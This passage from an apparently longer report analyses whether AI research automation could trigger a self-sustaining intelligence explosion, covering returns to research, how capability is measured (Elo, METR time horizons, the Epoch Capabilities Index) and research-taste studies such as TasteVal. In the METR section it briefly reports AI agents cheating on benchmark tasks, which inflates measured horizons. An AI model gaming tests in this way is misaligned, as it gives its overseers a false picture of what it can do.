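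A narrow measure also misses ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, owe much to work on computer vision. OpenAI's researchers also draw on academic work. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower g_R and raise r. It is unclear how much weight to give them, because academic methods may not work at the scale of frontier models.

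Research also depends on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues define the growth of effort as an average of the growth rates of the number of researchers, of experiment compute and of the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They reason that a company that minimizes its costs will buy each input until another dollar spent on any of them brings the same progress, so the share of spending on an input equals the elasticity of effort to that input.

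In their calculation for OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power takes about two-thirds of research spending. Computing power grows 3.7-fold a year and staff grows more slowly, so effort rises about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers r from 1.3 to just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1.

Total research spending is an imperfect measure of research effort. A company that doubles its budget does not necessarily double its effort, because it may have to pay higher wages or hire less productive people. Economists would normally correct for changes in prices, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index for AI research, where computing prices fall rapidly but wages do not.

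A more recent problem is that AI now contributes to the research itself. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Headcount doesn't include this contribution, so comparing recent efficiency gains with the number of employees could overstate r. Cunningham and colleagues could not find public figures for how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

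### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Ho and Whitfill object to using the equation, as well as to the data. Jones devised it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. A software intelligence explosion would raise research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. An equation that fits slow growth could easily fail when growth is that fast, and a better estimate of r would not solve this problem.

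Their main example is that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. If λ is above zero, a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has suggested an equation in which the current level of efficiency limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve. This seems more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if experiment compute stayed fixed, the effective returns could fall to about a third of their estimates, which would put every estimate below 1.

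They argue that statistical work on existing data has little more to offer and that experiments would now teach researchers more. They suggest the following:

- *Separating data from algorithms.* Researchers would train models with different combinations of old and new methods and data. If most past gains came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely.
- *Varying researchers' computing budgets.* Companies or funders would assign budgets at random and measure how many useful improvements each researcher finds. This would show how far progress depends on computing power rather than on people.
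- *Testing methods at different scales.* Researchers would check whether improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power would matter less.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such experiments have limits. Testing a method at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. A randomised trial of computing budgets would also cover a range far smaller than the increase in effort that full automation could bring.

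Forethought, which takes a software explosion more seriously, accepts that the estimates are rough and that r must fall eventually, but argues that it may not fall soon. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is no particular reason for progress to stop slightly above their level. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably also need far more computation in training than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Although a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments, better algorithms would reduce the computation each experiment needs.

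These arguments give some reason to expect a long run of further improvements, but they do not show that r is above 1 now or that it would stay there. Epoch AI is more cautious because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that software progress may depend on better chips. It therefore does not regard the estimates as strong evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion. Forethought's reply also leaves the problem of simultaneous research largely unresolved. The chess data are the only software data in these studies that give a reasonably precise estimate of λ. They come from a project whose testing grew by about a quarter each year, so it would be a guess to apply that estimate to a thousandfold rise in research effort over a few months.

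## Putting a number on intelligence

An equation in which more intelligent AI researchers do better research needs a number for their intelligence. Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike efficiency, which anyone can measure by counting the chips a method needs. Modelers therefore have to choose a measure, and their choice can change what the equation seems to show.

Before anyone can say how much more intelligent one system is than another, they have to agree on which is more intelligent, and Ord points out that even this is unsettled. Most AI researchers test a range of capabilities, but François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that can do less but learns faster might rank higher. Researchers who test capabilities still have to decide how much weight to give each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025)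 found that several of Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall level predicts, and worse on a benchmark that involves images, so their rank depends partly on how much coding counts. Even so, one number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, so a rough ranking is possible.

A ranking does not show how far apart its items are, though. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this problem, and it matters more for models of the feedback loop, which depend on how much each AI system improves on the last.

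### One history, several growth rates

Ord uses the example of chess, where the Elo ratings of the best programs have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. A player with three times an opponent's strength wins three games for every one lost. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points every year is growing exponentially in strength.

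The same thing happens with any quantity and its logarithm. Let C be capability on one scale and let B = log C. If C grows exponentially, then:

dC/dt = k · C

dB/dt = (1/C) · dC/dt = k

Suppose that C and research effort have both doubled every year, while B has grown by the same amount every year. Each year's gain in C is twice the last, so a unit of effort always yields the same gain in C. The gain in B from a unit of effort halves each year. From the same history, a modeller using C would report constant returns, and one using B would report steeply diminishing returns. The study of Stockfish avoided this problem by converting Elo points into savings in computing time.

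Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. The table shows the growth of one imaginary AI system on three scales, each a logarithm of the one before.

| Year | C | log₁₀ C | log₂(log₁₀ C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 100,000,000 | 8 | 3 |

Growth is faster than exponential on the first scale, exponential on the second and linear on the third. A self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is therefore well defined for efficiency, but for capability it is undefined until a scale is chosen.

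Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If C goes to infinity at a finite date, log C does too, only more slowly. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, so does the other. If growth is singular on one of them, it is singular on the other. The equation may still change form, though. If dC/dt = k · C² and B = log C, then dB/dt = k · e^B, which diverges on the same date but is not a power law. A modeller who assumes a constant exponent for capability is therefore also assuming a particular scale.

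This result is more useful to theorists than to observers. Ord notes that data from a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the equation. Observers could see the growth rate rise from year to year, but whether it rises depends on the scale.

### Harmless infinities

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is mean time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. A system that gets 90 per cent of its steps right makes a mistake every ten steps on average. At 99 per cent it makes one every hundred steps, and at 99.9 per cent one every thousand. At 100 per cent it never makes one, so the mean time between failures is infinite. A graph of this measure over time would have a vertical asymptote at the date when reliability reached 100 per cent, though a graph of reliability itself would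 not. Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently.

Broader measures may behave similarly. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose results a computer can check. Ord suggests that even with unlimited effective compute, a system built by today's methods might not do well in fields that have no clean way to score answers. Algorithmic efficiency could then diverge in a model while the AI system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

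### METR's time horizon

Current models of the loop mostly use one of two measures of capability. One is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Some forecasters also use the time horizon to infer which research tasks AI can take over.

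To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

log-odds of success = a − m · log₂ t

Here t is the human time, a reflects the agent's ability, and m is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Success and failure are equally likely when the right side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/m). GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

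If m is the same for all agents, ability relates to the horizon as Elo relates to playing strength, growing linearly when the horizon grows exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the abilities of 26 AI systems on an abstract scale, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

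Nguyen and Fithian also found that the gain in ability needed to multiply the horizon by a given factor depends on the starting point. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take people weeks or months, so a forecast that extends the trend that far has to assume how it rises.

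The measure stops working when an agent can do nearly all the tasks. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR 2026). METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. The estimate also depends on how METR counts cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

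The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but it would leave the growth rate unchanged because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount.

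METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Since AI research also requires judgement, a time horizon based on automatically checked tasks may overstate the capability that matters for the loop.

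### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only until the best models score close to 100 per cent, which Epoch AI finds usually takes one to three years. The index now uses 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty. They cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

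Ho and colleagues developed the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (I − D)))

I is the model's index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. A model scores 50 per cent when its index equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted I, D and s to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models. If an old model and a middling one were scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were scored on a hard benchmark, the middling model links the old and new ones.

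The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every I and D, or if we double every I and D and halve every s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a future model at 300 would not be "twice as intelligent" as GPT-5 in any meaningful sense.

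Even the distances depend on the assumed shape of the curve. With s = 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit, as does a rise from 73 to 88 per cent. A different S-shaped curve would make these two distances unequal.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, which has much larger units than the public index, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. They also fitted a conversion to METR's measure:

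time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · I − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units thus multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The same progress looks steady on the index and exponential in time horizons, and the data give no reason to treat either as the true scale of intelligence.

Combining benchmarks delays saturation but does not prevent it. The index still needs tests that are hard for the best models, and few models have done well on the newest ones. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are. The mix of benchmarks also affects the index, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

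These uncertainties make it hard to spot an acceleration early. In simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the index's growth rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady growth, their method reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time.

### When the scale cancels

A modeller can use any of these scales for some questions, such as whether efficiency growth sustains its own acceleration. The condition for this from Cunningham and colleagues multiplies the elasticities along the loop, and capability is only an intermediate step in that loop. If the modeller replaces C with C², a 1 per cent rise in C becomes a rise of about 2 per cent in the new measure. The elasticity of capability to efficiency doubles, the elasticity of research effort to capability halves, and their product stays the same. The same is true of any other smooth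 scale that keeps the AI systems in the same order, provided that both elasticities refer to the same level of capability.

Cunningham and colleagues define capability, C, as e raised to the power of Epoch AI's public index. They estimate the elasticity of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns to research of 1, acceleration sustains itself if the elasticity of research effort to capability exceeds 1/6.5, which means that each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. If Epoch AI rescaled the index so that each point was a tenth as large, the 6.5 would become 65 and the threshold would fall to about 1.5 per cent per point. The actual increase in research effort per point would shrink in proportion, so the rescaling would not change whether acceleration sustains itself.

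*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows something similar with two separately built indices. It estimates how quickly progress at the frontier erodes demand for existing AI models, by multiplying the effect of capability on demand by the yearly growth in capability. Compared with the study's own index, the Epoch index gave a larger effect per unit (2.05 against 1.85) but slower growth (1.16 units a year against 1.24), and the final rates differed by only 3 per cent. The rates agree because the indices are closely correlated (0.95). Algebra alone does not guarantee this agreement, because the indices use different benchmarks. An index that gave heavy weight to skills irrelevant to research could give a quite different product.

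The choice of scale does affect whether capability itself counts as accelerating. The condition for acceleration includes an extra term for how the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. Under their definition of capability, C, Cunningham and colleagues put this term near zero, because the index has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If they had used the index itself as C, each doubling of efficiency would still add 4.5 points, but those points would be a shrinking percentage of the total. The term would then be negative, and the same AI systems would need a stronger feedback loop to count as accelerating.

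## How much more research a more intelligent researcher produces

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration involves three elasticities, and they consider the response of research effort to capability the hardest to measure. This response depends on how much more a better AI researcher gets done than an ordinary one with the same chips, a question people were arguing about long before anyone had data on AI researchers.

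### Arguments from design and from evolution

Chalmers has a formal version of his proportionality thesis that does not need the concept of intelligence. Take any capacity G that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system could give to a machine it designs. G explodes if people can build a machine with more G than they have, and if every pair of later systems a and b with G(a) > G(b) satisfies:

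G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

For the thesis to hold, a 1 per cent increase in G must increase the capacity to design systems with G by at least 1 per cent, which is an elasticity of at least 1. An elasticity of 0.5 would produce roughly the dwindling gains in Chalmers's counterexample. He says the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

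The thesis is about the best machine a designer could ever build. It leaves out how long the work takes and how many designers share it, so it does not directly give an exponent for the research production equation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for evidence on the returns to reinvested cognition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His main example is human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and they grew over a few million years under ordinary natural selection. Yudkowsky argued that this growth should have stalled if improvements to brains had quickly become much harder to find. He expected higher returns for an AI that improves its own design, because it would become a better designer as it improved, while evolution did not become a better designer as it produced better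 brains.

The evidence for this is indirect. Brains kept growing, which shows that the benefits of extra intelligence continued to outweigh the energy it used. That could have happened because language and tools made intelligence more useful, even if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, put more weight on shared knowledge. He thought humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly because they could pass innovations on to one another, and that minds become capable by accumulating many modest pieces of knowledge. Modern science arose without any comparable change in human brains, which fits this account. If Hanson is right, a more intelligent AI would still have to gather a great deal of knowledge before it did much better research.

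### Trading quality against number

The simplest formula treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones:

effective AI researchers = K · C^γ

K is the computing power for running AI researchers, and C is their capability. Raising capability by 1 per cent increases research output as much as running γ per cent more copies.

Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, with C defined as e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's index by one point then increases research as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so on this formula one copy of GPT-5 would do as much research as 20 to 400 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

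Cunningham and colleagues derived γ from a 2023 study rather than by observing AI systems do research. In that study, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI examined how far developers can reduce training compute by using more compute to run the model, or the reverse. For example, a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each such technique to reduce either kind of compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) simplifies this to a one-for-one exchange, in which doubling the training compute makes up for halving the compute used to run the model.

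We can calculate γ from that exchange. Training compute that is 1 per cent larger raises C by about 6.5 per cent, and so raises C^γ by about 6.5γ per cent. If the extra training compute is worth 1 per cent more computing power at run time, 6.5γ equals 1 and γ is about 0.15. If it is worth 2 per cent more, γ is about 0.31.

This evidence is weak for several reasons. The two numbers in the calculation come from studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Each technique works over only about one factor of ten, while the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers a much wider range. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, but checking a research idea can require an expensive experiment. A model making a hundred attempts at one problem also differs from a hundred researchers working on different problems.

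Even if the range is right, it leaves little room for an explosion. Each index point raises research effort by γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, companies would have to spend more than half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 per cent per index point. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way would fall just short.

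Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

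### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in December 2025, separates writing code from research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the model multiplies the number of experiments by taste to get research effort.

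The model places an AI system on the scale of human differences and then converts its position into research value:

s = c + b · log₁₀(T · A)

taste = M^s

Here T · A is effective compute, and s is the number of standard deviations by which the AI's taste exceeds the median human researcher's. The constant c sets the starting point, b is the number of standard deviations that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds, and M is the factor by which one more standard deviation of taste multiplies research value.

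The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and the best researcher in a thousand's at 3.70. The best in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so M is about 1.53. A researcher at the 90th percentile then has a taste of about 1.7. These values rest largely on judgement, with some support from a survey that had only 12 responses.

Because the first equation takes a logarithm and the second an exponential, together they make a power law. With training compute fixed:

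taste ∝ A^q, where q = b · log₁₀ M

If only taste improves, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(q−β), so it rises if q is greater than β, the difficulty parameter. The developers call this case a "taste-only singularity". It requires AI researchers' judgement to improve faster than good ideas run out, but doesn't require more copies or chips. The full model also caps taste, so the power law holds only for a while.

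Functions other than a power law are also reasonable. *Pseudocode for the model*, a planning document for another simulation of AI progress, defines taste as a number of draws. A team with a taste of 10 draws ten possible experiments at random and runs the one expected to yield the most progress for the time it takes. The returns to taste then depend on how much experiments differ in value. Suppose their values follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation multiplies value by 2.7. Going from one draw to ten typically makes the chosen experiment 4.5 times as valuable. Going from ten to a hundred multiplies its value by another 2.6, and from a hundred to a thousand by 2.1. Each further tenfold increase in taste helps less, because few experiments are much better than the best one already drawn. The returns would diminish more slowly if a small number of experiments were vastly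 better than the rest.

### How much human researchers differ

The physicist William Shockley counted publications and patents at American research laboratories and reported in 1957 that output per scientist roughly followed a lognormal distribution. A few people produced many times as much as their typical colleague. He suggested that producing a paper requires doing about eight things well, including finding a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. If output is the product of these eight abilities, a scientist who is 50 per cent better at each produces about 25 times as much. This explanation would also justify the exponential in the research-taste function, since small advantages multiply.

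Two later studies connect output with measured ability. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematics by the age of 13. Among those who earned the same level of degree, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication decades later. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) studied contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the maximum score is 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.5 per cent more citations in later life. Compounded over ten points, that corresponds to about 30 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations.

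These results count against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold, at least within the human range. They are weaker evidence of how much ability itself increases research output, because talented teenagers are also more likely to get places at strong universities, good mentors and time for research, all of which raise output.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. With the AI Futures Model's value of M, a hundredfold difference would take 11 standard deviations, a wider gap than between any two researchers in a company. The two figures must measure different things. Total productivity includes speed, resources and choice of field, whereas taste is the value of an experiment. Publication and citation counts can also exaggerate differences, because whoever solves a problem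 first gets most of the credit, even if someone else would have solved it a year later.

This also weakens an argument based on Albert Einstein's career. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that being slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections can make some research problems much faster to solve, so small gains in intelligence near Einstein's level could bring large gains in research. This plausibly explains his success, but a single case cannot show how large the effect is.

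For an intelligence explosion, the important question is how much research productivity rises with intelligence above the level of the best human. In the AI Futures Model's survey, each standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was worth about as much as each one between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 in mind and 0.95 if they had 100. This gives no sign that the gains shrink near the top of the human range, though 12 answers are weak evidence.

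Beyond that range there are no people to compare. The model's formula gives an AI system nine standard deviations above the median a taste of about 45. In a normal distribution, only one person in about nine billion billion would be that good, so the figure is an extrapolation far beyond any observation. Chess programs show that the best human need not be near a natural limit. But unlike research, chess has fixed rules and a clear result after every game.

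Estimates also differ on how far more computing power moves an AI along the human scale. On standardised exams, GPT-4 scored between half a standard deviation and nearly two above GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. That suggests about one standard deviation for each factor of ten. By contrast, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates the range from three standard deviations below average IQ to three above with about a hundredfold difference in effective training compute, or three standard deviations for each factor of ten. Neither figure measures research ability, but with M at 1.53, the exam figure makes q about 0.18 and the IQ figure makes it 0.55. If β is 0.5, close to the estimate from computer chess, improving taste alone would sustain an acceleration only under the IQ figure.

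### Measuring the taste of AI systems

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the experimental taste of AI systems directly and compared it with that of human experts. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. An AI system called the Researcher proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote all the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run could use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts worked under the same rules with the same AI coder, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

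The multiplier measures research taste by the computing time it saves. A researcher that needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a score that took the baseline 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best AI system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading AI systems, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

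Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 index points. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so if gains in efficiency work like gains in training compute, q is 4.5 divided by the number of points per doubling of taste.

| Basis | Index points per doubling of taste | q |
|---|---|---|
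| AI systems up to December 2025 | 15.7 | 0.29 |
| Kokotajlo's estimates, August 2026 | about 8 | 0.56 |
| AI systems since December 2025 | 4.6 | 0.98 |

The 95 per cent interval for the recent trend, 3.1 to 8.8 points, gives a q between about 0.5 and 1.5. On this trend, taste improves almost in proportion to efficiency, far faster than any of the figures based on human differences suggest. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate in the AI Futures Model with 4.6 points, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

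They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which better AI had raised research effort only by making AI researchers more productive. Better taste also makes experiment compute more productive, by about 15 per cent per index point. If AI directs all the research and companies pay no human researchers, the loop sustains itself when γ is above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. Most of the 0.15 to 0.3 range is above that threshold. If people still account for a third of research spending, only the upper half of the range is high enough to sustain the loop, and none of it is once experiments account for more than about 30 per cent of spending.

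The recent trend comes from less than a year of data, and it depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how long the AI took to reach them. The score relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The two results are compatible because, when scores rise slowly late in a run, an AI that does slightly better can reach the experts' final score in much less time. The time saved is the more relevant measure for the feedback loop, but it shows how quickly AI systems reach results that experts can already get, and is much weaker evidence of whether they can get results that experts cannot.

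Real research also lacks TasteVal's quick and accurate scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. If the drops are real, unclear goals roughly halve the level of taste without necessarily slowing its growth.

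TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it does not test whether an AI can choose one worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later published in the same fields. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take and worse at turning them into concrete approaches. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI systems context similar to that behind 152 leading conference papers, and the systems often failed to reach the same key decisions.

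Departing from what people did is not necessarily a fault, since a better researcher might choose differently. But in *IdeaTaste*, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on expected success, and ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This suggests that AI systems are worse at choosing an approach than at running a series of experiments on a fixed problem. If choosing also improves more slowly, a q of 0.98 is too high for research taste as a whole.

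### When quality and number both improve

In the simple loop, the ability of AI researchers stays constant. If instead each tenfold increase in effective compute raised their ability by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation doubled what a researcher produces, output per researcher would grow as A^0.30, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. This is nearly the same q as in TasteVal's trend before December 2025.

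If the number of researchers also grows in proportion to A, research effort is:

R = K · A · A^0.30 = K · A^1.30

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the returns to research are 0.8, so growth slows if the loop only adds more copies. If the researchers also get better, the product 1.30 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 1.04 is just above 1, so growth accelerates. The growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.02 and doubles only after efficiency has improved by a factor of about 10^15. If efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, the solution diverges after 45 years.

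The example applies the duplication parameter, λ, to the quality of researchers as well as their number. That is probably too pessimistic, because better judgement in one researcher does not cause more duplicated work. The AI Futures Model instead adjusts for diminishing returns to parallel work first, then multiplies by taste. With the same numbers, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.4 + 0.30 − 0.5), or A^0.20. It doubles once efficiency has risen 32-fold, and the equation diverges in four and a half years. The speed of an explosion can therefore change tenfold depending on where quality enters the equation.

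Whether an intelligence explosion happens can depend on how much more a more intelligent researcher produces. If each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.53 instead of 2, as in the AI Futures Model, q falls to 0.18. Growth then slows if duplication reduces the value of quality and accelerates otherwise.

Both versions assume that the same gain in efficiency can provide both better researchers and more of them, but often it can provide only one or the other. Suppose a new training method is four times as efficient. A company could train a model of the same size with the same computing power and get the ability that used to require four times as much. Each copy would need as much computing power to run as before, so the number of copies would not change. Alternatively, the company could reach the old level of ability with a quarter of the training compute. The best size for a model grows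 roughly with the square root of training compute, so the new model would be about half as large, and the company could run about twice as many copies.

In the hypothetical example, each copy of the better model produces 1.5 times as much. If duplication applies to both quality and number, the better model speeds up progress by 18 per cent and doubling the number of copies speeds it up by 32 per cent, so the company should choose more copies. If duplication applies only to number, the better model speeds up progress by about 50 per cent, and the company should choose the better model.

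To get both in full, the company also needs methods that make a model of a given size and ability cheaper to run. Researchers do find such methods, but some of the fall in running costs came from training smaller models that match older, larger ones. Treating that as both cheaper running and better training would count the same gain twice. So 1.04 is close to the most that these assumptions allow if duplication also affects quality.

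### Whether number can replace quality

K · C^γ implies that enough weak researchers can do the work of any strong one. The standard research production equation makes the same assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to it with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quality and number were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. The paper finds this implausible. The students could run many more experiments but might never think of the important one.

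Some cases outside AI are clearer. For example, no number of chimpanzees would prove a theorem. A large group can divide up a task its members understand, and try many options when a good result is easy to recognise. Size helps less when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind, or when no member can tell a good idea from a bad one.

If this objection is right, simple models overstate what a company gains by running more copies of today's AI systems, so an efficiency explosion could stall even with r above 1. They also understate the effect of an AI good enough to have ideas that no number of earlier systems could have had. Progress might then be slow until AI reaches some level of ability and much faster afterwards, which no constant value of γ can represent.

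TasteVal offers some support for the view that today's AI systems lack such ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by novelty. Most adjusted or combined published methods. None had a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts invented nothing in their submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. In another test, more computing power seemed to improve taste somewhat. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while it waited for experiments, it needed less experimental computing by a factor of 1.38, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

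The opposite view is that more intelligence soon stops helping, because research depends on information that thinking cannot supply. Progress may be limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments, or by chance, since two training runs with the same design can give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Assuming that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because of random variation between runs, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best AI systems had already closed about half the gap between these two figures. However intelligent a researcher is, it can avoid only a limited number of experiments by predicting their results, though it could still gain by thinking of better experiments to run.

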